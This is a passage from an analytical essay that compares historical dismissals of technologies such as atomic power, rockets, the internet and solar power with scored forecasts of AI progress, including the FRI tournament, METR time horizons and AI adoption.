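He had good grounds. The year before, two of his colleagues had built a machine that fired protons (the nuclei of hydrogen atoms) at lithium. A lithium nucleus hit by a proton split and released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single particles). But only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. If each proton carried one million electronvolts, the machine used about six million times as much energy as the reactions released. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, compares the method to making antimatter in a particle accelerator and burning it as fuel.

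Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, read about the speech in a newspaper. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he thought of a way round the problem the next day, at a street crossing in London. Rutherford's calculation assumed that every reaction needed fresh energy from the machine. Szilard imagined an element whose nucleus splits when a neutron (a particle with no electric charge) strikes it, and gives off two neutrons. Each of those could split another nucleus, so the number of reactions would double at every step. After 80 steps it would reach 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

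Szilard did not know of any such element. He suspected beryllium, because an error in the published mass of helium made beryllium look unstable. He tried and failed to raise £2,000 to search through all the elements. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. So a neutral observer in 1933 would have been comparing a careful calculation by the world's leading expert with an idea that depended on an element nobody had identified.

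Other experts were divided. Badash and colleagues found three American scientists who agreed with Rutherford in the press and two who did not, including Ernest Lawrence, who called releasing atomic energy "purely a matter of marksmanship". Albert Einstein thought in 1934 that the effort was fruitless, and in 1936 Niels Bohr said the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned. The Russian theorist Lev Landau made the best forecast, saying in 1934 that charged particles would probably not work, but that a reaction started by neutrons and releasing further neutrons would solve the problem.

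In December 1938, German chemists found the missing ingredient for a chain reaction when they discovered that neutrons split uranium. Even then, Enrico Fermi, the leading authority on neutrons, replied "Nuts!" when his colleague Isidor Rabi passed on Leo Szilard's warning about a chain reaction. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, recounts that Fermi called it a remote possibility and put it at 10 per cent. Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote if they might die of it. Fermi went on to build the first working reactor, which started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

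Clarke used Rutherford as an example of a failure of imagination. That fits the version of his remark in *The Times*, which draws a conclusion about all methods from the poor results of known ones. It fits Rutherford himself less well, because around 1930 he had quietly told a senior defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country. In a 1936 lecture, he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce them with little energy. If he limited his remark to the means then available, it was true, and Clarke's categories don't cover a correct statement that newspapers repeated without its conditions.

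### The New York Times and Goddard's rocket

On 13 January 1920, *The New York Times* published an unsigned editorial about Robert Goddard, a physicist at Clark University in Massachusetts. In *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* (1919), Goddard sought a way to lift instruments above about 20 miles, the limit for balloons. But according to Air & Space's *The Misunderstood Professor*, the Smithsonian, which had funded the work, issued a press release that led to headlines about hitting the moon.

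*In 1920 The New York Times Didn't Understand Vacuums* reproduces the editorial in full. The editorial's writer accepted that the rocket was a promising way to reach the top of the atmosphere, but argued that firing it in space would have no effect because there would be nothing for the explosion to push against. The writer joked that Goddard seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools".

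A rocket pushes against its own exhaust, so it does not need air around it. If a rocket of 100 kilograms throws one kilogram of gas backwards at 2,000 metres a second, the remaining 99 kilograms gain about 20 metres a second forwards. The calculation is the same in air and in a vacuum, and it follows from laws Isaac Newton published in 1687. Goddard had also fired small rocket chambers in a vacuum and found that they worked at least as well as in air.

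Wooster Physicists' *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* records further mockery in 1929, when a local newspaper joked about how far Goddard's "moon rocket" had missed. By then he had flown the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose 12.5 metres in March 1926. On 17 July 1969, with three astronauts on their way to the moon, the *Times* printed a correction saying that further investigation had confirmed Newton's findings. Popular Science's *New York Times to NASA* (2009) reprinted the correction for the fortieth anniversary. Astronautics Now objects that its wording suggests there was still some doubt in 1920.

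Clarke's division does not fit this case either. The writer was wrong about school physics and could have asked a physicist. He was not avoiding a conclusion that the facts supported, and no vital fact was still undiscovered. His only evidence that he might be mistaken was the Smithsonian's support for Goddard, which he mentioned and then joked about. The editorial is also a poor example of an expert's dismissal, because Goddard was the expert. The writer did concede that a rocket might reach the moon if it left the atmosphere fast enough.

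### Clifford Stoll and the internet

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer famous for tracking down a hacker, had used computer networks for two decades when he wrote an essay for *Newsweek* in February 1995. He predicted that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper" and that no computer network would change how government works. He also mocked the idea that people would soon buy books over the internet.

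His evidence came from using the internet. He had searched for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and got hundreds of files, none of which answered the question. He complained that nobody checked what people posted. He thought the internet was no threat to shops because it had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople.

These were all real defects in 1995, but Stoll had no reason to think they were permanent. Programmers were already working on payment. In August 1994 a man in Philadelphia bought a CD online with an encrypted credit-card number, and *The New York Times* reported it. Amazon began selling books to the public five months after Stoll's essay. Better search took longer, and Google did not appear until 1998. By January 1995 the number of computers connected to the internet had risen to 4.9 million, from 2.2 million a year earlier and about 1.3 million in January 1993.

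Stoll was right that no CD-ROM would replace a good teacher, and his complaint about unchecked information still holds. In 2010 he called the essay a "howler" and wrote that he now reminds himself he might be wrong.

Stoll's mistake has elements of both of Clarke's failures, since the growth figures were public but good search engines depended on ideas that nobody had published. It also falls partly outside Clarke's scheme, which mainly concerns what people can build, because Stoll was predicting what people would want to use. He assumed that shoppers would miss the salespeople.

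### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes an annual report called the *World Energy Outlook*. For years its main scenario showed far less growth in solar power than followed. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra made this well known with a chart in which the actual additions climb steeply while each year's projection runs almost flat. The table gives rounded figures in gigawatts. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, though solar panels reach their full output only in strong sunlight.)

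| Edition | Average yearly additions in the main scenario | Actual additions that year | Actual additions five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | About 20 | About 30 | About 100 (2017) |
| 2014 | About 30 | About 40 | About 115 (2019) |
| 2016 | About 45 | About 75 | About 175 (2021) |
| 2018 | About 90 | About 100 | About 450 (2023) |

In each of these editions, the IEA expected that over the next two decades the world would add fewer panels a year on average than it was already adding. A forecast of no change in yearly additions would have been more accurate, but still far too low.

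The IEA replies that a scenario is not a forecast. Its main scenario works out what would happen if governments did what they had already announced, and governments later did more. This is a fair answer for one edition, but governments had been strengthening their support for years, and the projections kept missing in the same direction. Since the 1970s, the price of panels had also fallen by roughly 20 per cent every time the total number produced doubled. Cheaper panels attracted more buyers, whose orders brought the price down further. In 2020 the agency's head, Fatih Birol, called solar "the new king" of the world's electricity markets.

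Clarke would probably have called this a failure of nerve, because the trend was visible. But the IEA's analysts knew solar power was possible and were wrong only about how fast it would grow. Clarke's distinction between two ways of wrongly calling something impossible is little help with errors of that kind.

### Remarks that nobody can trace

Lists of bad predictions usually include some that may never have been made. In 1943 Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, is supposed to have said that there was a world market for "maybe five computers". Nobody has found a record of it. The most likely origin is a 1953 shareholders' meeting, where his son, Thomas Watson Jr., said that IBM had expected five orders for one new machine and received eighteen. If so, a report of unexpectedly good sales was later retold as a dismissal of computers.

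The telegraph company Western Union supposedly rejected the telephone in a memo, usually dated 1876, as having "too many shortcomings" to be useful, but no historian has produced the original. Within about two years of that date, the company was running its own telephone business in competition with Alexander Graham Bell's, so its managers plainly saw some value in the invention.

Ken Olsen, founder of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, probably said in 1977 that nobody had any reason to have a computer at home. He later said he meant a central computer that controlled the whole house, turning on the lights and choosing the meals, and he had computers in his own home. We can't check this explanation against a full transcript, so the remark is weak evidence of what he thought about personal computers.

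None of these remarks includes an argument, so even if all three were genuine, we could not identify the faulty inference the way we can in Newcomb's article.

### Doubters who were right

We can't learn how often dismissals are wrong from a list of wrong dismissals, even if every quotation is accurate. An editor who wants twenty embarrassing examples will find them whether experts are wrong one time in ten or nine times in ten. Because the list would look about the same either way, it should not change our estimate of how often experts are wrong.

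Newcomb's 1901 article dismissed a rainmaking project, a dismissal that lists of experts' mistakes leave out. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off explosives in the sky. Newcomb compared this to blowing up the water in New York Harbor to make high tide, and pointed out that air releases its moisture only under the right conditions. Nobody could reliably attribute any rain to the explosions. Newcomb also doubted that steerable balloons would ever become an ordinary way of carrying passengers and freight, and they never did.

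Cold fusion is a better-known case. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, in a jar at room temperature. They had used a palladium electrode to pass an electric current through heavy water (water containing deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen), and measured more heat than they could explain by chemistry. Utah's legislature soon set aside $5 million for research.

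Physicists objected that the jar should have given off far more radiation. About half of all fusions between deuterium nuclei release a neutron, so one watt of heat from ordinary deuterium fusion produces nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to endanger anyone nearby. Fleischmann and Pons reported tens of thousands a second, and could explain the difference only by proposing a kind of fusion that nobody had seen.

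Some laboratories reported confirmations in the first weeks. A group at Georgia Tech announced that it had detected neutrons, then withdrew the claim when it found that its detector was reacting to heat. By the summer, teams at the California Institute of Technology, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Britain's Harwell laboratory had looked for the effect without finding it. In November a panel for the US Department of Energy concluded that the evidence was not convincing. Thirty years later a research programme funded by Google tried again with modern equipment and also found no sign of fusion.

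Clarke had proposed a rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist who says something is possible is almost certainly right. Fleischmann was 61 and a fellow of the Royal Society when he claimed to have achieved cold fusion, and Clarke remained sympathetic to cold fusion for years.

Nuclear power also fell short of what its promoters promised. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Some of his defenders think he meant fusion, which the commission was researching in secret, but most listeners thought he meant the reactors that engineers were then designing. Reactors now supply nearly a fifth of America's electricity, but they cost far more to build than their promoters had expected, and American utilities cancelled more than a hundred that they had ordered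 or planned.

Anyone who knew the electricity business in 1954 could have seen that free fuel would remove only part of the cost of electricity. In an invented example, a household pays 10 cents for a unit of electricity, including 3 cents for fuel. If the fuel became free, the unit would still cost 7 cents, because the company has to build the power station and run wires to the house. A few years earlier, Guy Suits, General Electric's director of research, had warned that atomic power would be expensive, even though his company hoped to sell reactors.

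The Segway was a two-wheeled electric vehicle that balanced itself while the rider stood on it. Its inventor, Dean Kamen, unveiled it in December 2001 and said it would be to the car what the car had been to the horse and buggy. The investor John Doerr expected the company to reach a billion dollars in sales faster than any before it, and Kamen planned to be making 10,000 machines a week within about a year. The company sold about 140,000 before it stopped making the original model in 2020, equal to 14 weeks of production at the planned rate.

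The Segway worked, and reviewers enjoyed riding it. But it cost about $5,000, it was heavy to carry up steps, and many cities would not allow it on the pavement. A doubter could have pointed to each of these problems at launch. Kamen was badly wrong about the Segway, but he was partly right that cities would move towards small electric vehicles, which became common from about 2017, when companies began renting out much cheaper scooters.

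### What people could have seen at the time

We can compare the two groups by asking what evidence an outsider could have found when the dispute began.

| Claim and date | Working demonstration | Independent confirmation | Falling cost or growing use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, 1903 | Unmanned models, and gliders with pilots | Several glider builders | Little | Success within weeks |
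| Power from atoms, 1933 | None | None | None | Reactor in 1942 |
| Rockets in space, 1920 | Small chambers fired in a vacuum | Newton's laws, long tested | None | Moon landing in 1969 |
| Internet for shopping and news, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Both | Success within about a decade |
| Rapid growth of solar power, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Both | Faster than almost anyone expected |
| Cold fusion, 1989 | Claimed | Most attempts failed | None | Failure |
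| Electricity too cheap to meter, 1954 | Small reactors | American and Soviet reactors | No commercial record | Failure |
| Segway to replace cars, 2001 | Yes | Yes | None | Failure |

Working demonstrations do not distinguish the technologies that succeeded from those that failed. The Segway and the early nuclear reactors worked, but their promoters had promised popularity and low prices, which a demonstration cannot establish. A demonstration was much better evidence for flight, because Newcomb doubted that a machine of useful size could get off the ground at all.

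The lack of independent confirmation was strong evidence against cold fusion, because the experiment was cheap and dozens of laboratories tried it. It was weaker evidence against atomic power in 1933, when there was no experiment to repeat. An observer who insisted on confirmation would have rightly rejected cold fusion, but would also have rejected atomic power, which turned out to be possible. The two claims differed in that Fleischmann and Pons said they had already produced the effect, whereas Szilard had only described what someone would need to find.

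Falling cost and growing use look like the best signs that a dismissed technology will succeed, because the internet and solar power had them and none of the failures did. These signs are most relevant to claims that many people will soon use something that already works, and could not have helped anyone judge whether uranium would split.

Eight cases are far too few to establish any of this. Suppose falling cost had nothing to do with success, and we assigned the two "both" entries at random among the eight claims. The chance that the two would go to successes is (5/8) × (4/7), or about 36 per cent. A sign that all five successes had and all three failures lacked would be more impressive, since chance would produce that pattern only once in 56 random assignments. But that figure holds only if someone chose the sign before knowing the outcomes, and the people who proposed these signs already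 knew them.

The cases are also a biased sample, because we remember the inventions that someone famous was wrong about, whether they succeeded or failed. Kahn and Wiener's list of 100 innovations is closer to a fair sample, since they wrote it before anyone knew which would succeed. A better test would be to take every invention that newspapers called revolutionary in a single year, record which of these signs each one had at the time, and only then look up what became of it.

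## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

A fair test of doubters and enthusiasts uses forecasts they wrote down, with probabilities, before anyone knew the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collected many such forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people who had proved accurate in earlier tournaments. The others were experts, many of them on the dangers the tournament covered, such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for accuracy and persuasiveness.

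### Four results that few participants expected

By mid-2025 FRI could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the questions concerned tests of AI. Three were about MATH (problems from mathematics contests), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

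| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the first three rows, the table gives the probability each group assigned to AI systems scoring at least as high as they did. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3 per cent has a squared error of 0.95, and the experts' forecast of 8.6 per cent has a squared error of 0.84. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50 per cent would have had an error of only 0.25.

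The experts did better on these questions, but they were an unusual group. Readers who commented on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had also attended an effective altruism meeting, and many people in that movement worry about AI. A random sample of AI researchers might have given lower probabilities.

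### Where the no-change rule did well

Participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology and overestimated its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much. Someone who doubted every claim of rapid progress would have been right about both technologies.

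Over all 38 questions, individual participants beat neither the no-change rule, which forecasts that things will stay as they are, nor a simple program that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

Questions about unlikely events make the no-change rule look better than it is until one of the events happens. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 possible disasters a 5 per cent chance, and the rule gives each a zero chance. If none happens, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.0025 and the rule's is a perfect 0. If one happens, the forecaster scores 0.0475 and the rule scores 0.05, which is slightly worse. Thirty-eight questions over three years are too few to show how the rule would do when rare events happen.

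Predicting no change would have done badly on the AI benchmarks. In July 2022 the best score on MATH was about 50 per cent, so the no-change forecast for 2024 was also about 50 per cent. The experts' median forecast was 80 per cent, and the actual score was higher.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasts. FRI found weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but not that they beat the trend. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

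In the 2022 tournament, participants who were more accurate on the short-term questions were not noticeably more or less worried about long-term danger than the others. The median expert had put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. The experts' better record on AI benchmarks is therefore little reason to prefer their figure.

### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

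Forecasters had also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics before the tournament. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the site Hypermind to predict the best scores on several benchmarks in each of the next four years. They predicted 12.7 per cent on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that many thought anything above 20 per cent extremely unlikely. The result was 50.3 per cent. A single Google model, Minerva, raised the record to that level around the deadline from about 7 per cent, which was below the forecast.

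Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in*. The best MATH score, 69.6 per cent, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41 per cent chance to a result that low or lower. The best MMLU score, 86.4 per cent, fell at his 66th percentile. Both were well within the range he expected. The combined forecast of users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than his.

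The Hypermind forecasters missed again on MMLU. Their median forecast was only 72.5 per cent, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models would probably score 74.2, so they could have improved it without foreseeing an invention. Many superforecasters in FRI's tournament also seem to have missed the news about Minerva. In their first round of forecasts, made at about the time Google announced it, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55 per cent.

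*The AI Risk Spectrum* cites this history as evidence that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade", but Steinhardt's second year doesn't fit that description. In 2022 he thought experts underestimated progress even more than other forecasters did, but he was judging them by hallway conversations. Experts who had written down probabilities and had some reason to be careful did better than the generalists.

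A forecast's score also depends on the question's rules. Shortly after the 2023 deadline, researchers reported 84.3 per cent on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Steinhardt's question assumed that models, like pupils in these contests, had no calculator. A forecast that AI would reach 80 per cent that summer was therefore wrong under his rules, but would have been nearly right if models had been allowed to run code.

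### An economist's bet on his own exam

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, had won every public bet that had come due, often by betting against dramatic change. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT one of his midterm exams and graded it a D. He then bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get an A on five of six of his exams before the end of January 2029.

GPT-4 got an A on the same exam in March 2023. Caplan then gave it a newer exam, in case it had seen answers to the old one during training, and it got another A. He wrote: "AI enthusiasts have cried wolf for decades. GPT-4 is the wolf."

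Caplan's original doubt was reasoned scepticism, because he tested the system, named the result that would prove him wrong and changed his mind when he saw it. His mistake was to infer from one model's poor mark that month what AI would be unable to do for six years. His success in earlier bets gave little warning of this, since following the rule on Alexander's rock, that nothing ever changes, would have won many of them too.

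### The expert panel

FRI now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters predict what will happen by specific dates. In late 2025 FRI asked them about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

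The benchmark's problems change every few months, so later models may score lower on a new set, but the forecast will still have been too low because the question counts the best score on any set. A reader pointed out in the comments that the set contained only 15 hard problems. The forecast of 14 per cent was therefore equivalent to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Before that, four leading models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different ones. The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but a difference of about three problems is a small sample for judging how badly they understand AI.

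A critic found a more basic flaw in another of the panel's questions. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description at that point. FRI first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* explains that a forecaster who expects 30 per cent of the panel to choose "slow" will answer 30 whether they are barely confident or almost certain of that figure. FRI corrected its wording. The critic also objected that the "slow" scenario involved a great deal of progress and might push people's answers upwards.

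Small changes in wording can greatly change people's estimates of low probabilities. In an earlier FRI survey, members of the public, answering in percentages, gave a median of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100. In another version, which used odds and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

### METR's time horizon

Many benchmarks reach their maximum within a year or two, so forecasters have looked for a measure that can keep rising. METR, the organisation that sent two researchers to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, uses the length of task that an AI system can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in programming, and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. It fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

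P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the system's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is one half. If k were 1, a system with a horizon of four hours would succeed at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks.

At the end of 2025, the longest time horizon METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. This means the model would probably complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person who is new to the project nearly five hours. It doesn't mean the model could work for that long or be left unsupervised for an afternoon. In ordinary work, people often know a project well, and many tasks have no clear test of success.

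Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR investigators, predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest reported horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, which would require it to double about every five months. She warned that METR would need new tasks to measure a horizon that long accurately. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and said that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra's forecast looks reasonable, but it may never be scored properly. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), FRI asked its panel to forecast the same measure, and those forecasts could be equally difficult to score.

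### One-year forecasts by enthusiasts

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of who was accurate. AI Digest ran a survey of this kind for 2025. Its 421 participants represented the enthusiasts well, at least on capability. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10 per cent.

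Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares participants' answers with the results. Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the result, and the last column shows how many of these ranges did.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
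| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| FrontierMath (first three tiers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

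These enthusiasts predicted benchmark scores much more accurately than FRI's tournament participants had. They had to predict only one year ahead, and they could see how fast scores had risen since 2022. They overestimated scores on software repairs, perhaps partly because the benchmark's faulty checks kept scores down. Their most striking error was on revenue, which reached almost twice their forecast. Some of this error came from an out-of-date starting figure, but a forecaster who tripled the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have predicted only about $19 billion.

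On most benchmarks, the share of participants' ranges that contained the actual result was close to the ideal 80 per cent. For revenue it was only 58 per cent, and the other ranges were too narrow or too low. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance.

Cotra came third in the survey. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been too high for almost every benchmark, with FrontierMath the main exception. Her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was too low, whereas enthusiasts are usually accused of being impressed by test scores and then overestimating how much people will pay for the product.

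For the end of 2026, Cotra predicted combined yearly revenue of $110 billion for the same three companies and a score of 169 on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Press reports citing unnamed sources put OpenAI's revenue near $70 billion a year in September and Anthropic's above $65 billion by the end of July. If the reports are right, she has underestimated revenue again. Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September, two points below her forecast with more than three months left.

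### Dates that came too soon

Longer and bolder forecasts by enthusiasts have done worse. *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score at the end of that year was 80.9 per cent. Early in 2026 the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the events they described in words were on schedule.

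In the scenario, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, this would take about 35 months and happen in early 2028. That is a modest delay for such a dramatic claim, but the 2025 predictions were easier to get right because they mostly extended existing trends. Their rough accuracy is therefore weak evidence for the scenario's later claim that AI research will speed itself up. The authors also graded their own predictions, and verbal predictions are easier to grade generously than numerical ones.

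In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within a year. Google had said the previous autumn that AI generated about a quarter of its new code, and nothing suggests that the whole industry reached 90 per cent by September. In October Amodei said that the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. But he had not limited it to those companies in March, and most listeners would have thought he meant code in general. The forecast was wrong by its own deadline, although AI's share of code was rising fast.

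Metaculus users' forecasts of when general AI will arrive have moved both earlier and later. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives their median dates in October 2022 as 2028 for a "weakly general" AI system, which has to pass several different tests, and 2040 for a more demanding kind. After ChatGPT appeared, the date for the weaker system moved up to about 2026. By July 2026 it had slipped to August 2028, and the date for the stronger system was October 2032.

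Over nearly four years, the forecast date for the weaker system ended up about where it started, so the remaining wait shrank from roughly six years to two. Anyone who relied on the 2026 date has reason to be disappointed, but the shrinking wait differs from the old pattern in which human-level AI was always twenty years away. FRI's expert panel is more cautious, and its median expert gives 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. However, the panel's definition requires a machine to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

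### Four surprises with a shared cause

The tournament's four AI results look like overwhelming evidence that superforecasters are biased against AI. All four landed in about the top fifth of what superforecasters expected (or, for the Olympiad, the earliest fifth). For well-calibrated forecasters, only one result in five should land there. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four doing so would be about 0.2⁴, or 1 in 600.

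The four results were not independent, because the same advances in language models raised all four scores. A forecaster who underestimated those advances would have been wrong four times for one reason. If the four results always rose and fell together, the chance would be 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 600. The actual chance is somewhere in between, and nobody can calculate it from the four results alone.

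The tournament's other forecasts suggest a shared cause for the low benchmark predictions. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that superforecasters expected spending on training the largest AI models to grow by 6.4 to 11 per cent a year, while Epoch's range was 34 to 91 per cent. Over six years, the superforecasters' rates would less than double spending, while Epoch's would multiply it by 6 to 49. Superforecasters also expected training methods to improve more slowly. Someone who held both beliefs would naturally predict low scores on every benchmark, even without any special opinion about mathematics or exams.

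### Stock arguments in the tournament

A low probability doesn't by itself show that a forecaster reflexively dismissed AI. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 2.3 per cent chance, about one in 43 of them will happen, and the Olympiad result might have been one of those. To find out whether superforecasters were dismissing AI, we have to look at their reasons and at what they did when the evidence changed.

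The teams' written reasons include some familiar arguments. One team mentioned "previous bold claims on impending AGI (Kurzweil for example) that didn't pan out". Another contrasted forecasters who extended recent trends with those who took "the long view" of about 75 years of optimistic predictions. One relayed the argument that we might be living in a simulation whose makers would stop us from building AGI.

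Other reasons were specific enough that evidence could show them to be wrong. Some participants argued that most human behaviour has left no digital record for a model to learn from. Others expected spending to reach a limit because it would soon exceed the budgets of the largest companies, an argument that has held up poorly. Some compared AI with driverless cars, where the last few per cent of the problem had taken most of the work.

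The reasons Hadshar collects concern the date of AGI and the risk of catastrophe, so we cannot use them to explain the low forecasts on the four tests. On MATH, *AI forecasting two years in* quotes one participant who had read about the failure of Steinhardt's first forecasts and took it as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Superforecasters as a group also raised their MATH forecasts between the first round and the last, after Minerva appeared. The increase was too small, but people who reject a claim whatever the evidence would not have raised their forecasts at all. On the available evidence, stock arguments played some part in the late dates for AGI, while outdated information and low estimates of spending better explain the errors on benchmarks.

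Superforecasters do not always expect the least from AI. In a 2026 survey, FRI's panel predicted when an AI system would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objects to calling the superforecasters bullish, because many of them added that an early win would mean little. The test has many questions about weather, sport and share prices, where quick access to data helps a machine, and new systems enter every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the superforecasters stated their doubts before the result, and anyone can check them by scoring the machines separately on questions about politics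 and war.

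## Whether AI's effects on work and output match its capabilities

Most scored AI forecasts are about what the systems can do. AI's effects on jobs and economic growth also depend on how quickly people adopt them, and the best-argued doubts are now about the speed of adoption. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University accept that AI is improving fast but expect its effects on the economy to take decades.

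### From invention to reorganisation

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call AI a normal technology, like electricity and the internet. They divide the route from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as the LLM. Second, companies turn it into products, such as tools that write software. Third, people start using the products. Fourth, organisations reorganise work and governments adapt laws. In a 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that this last stage had not really started even in software, where people took up AI early.

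A good method can still make a poor product if it is unreliable. Suppose an agent completes 70 per cent of a firm's tasks. The firm can hand those tasks over if they are always of the same kinds, but if the failures are unpredictable, somebody has to check every task. Narayanan's team tested models released by three leading companies over about two years, and found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The reliability score combines about a dozen measures that the team chose, so its rise isn't directly comparable with the rise in accuracy. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* adds that developers need feedback from real use to improve a product, so slow adoption can also hold back the earlier stages of development.

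Counting users also exaggerates how far a technology has spread. In a 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that almost a year after OpenAI released its slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. According to the slides for Narayanan's World Bank lecture, 40 per cent of adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of American working hours involved it. If AI saved a quarter of those hours, labour productivity (output per hour worked) would rise by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. These figures date from before most people had heard of AI agents.

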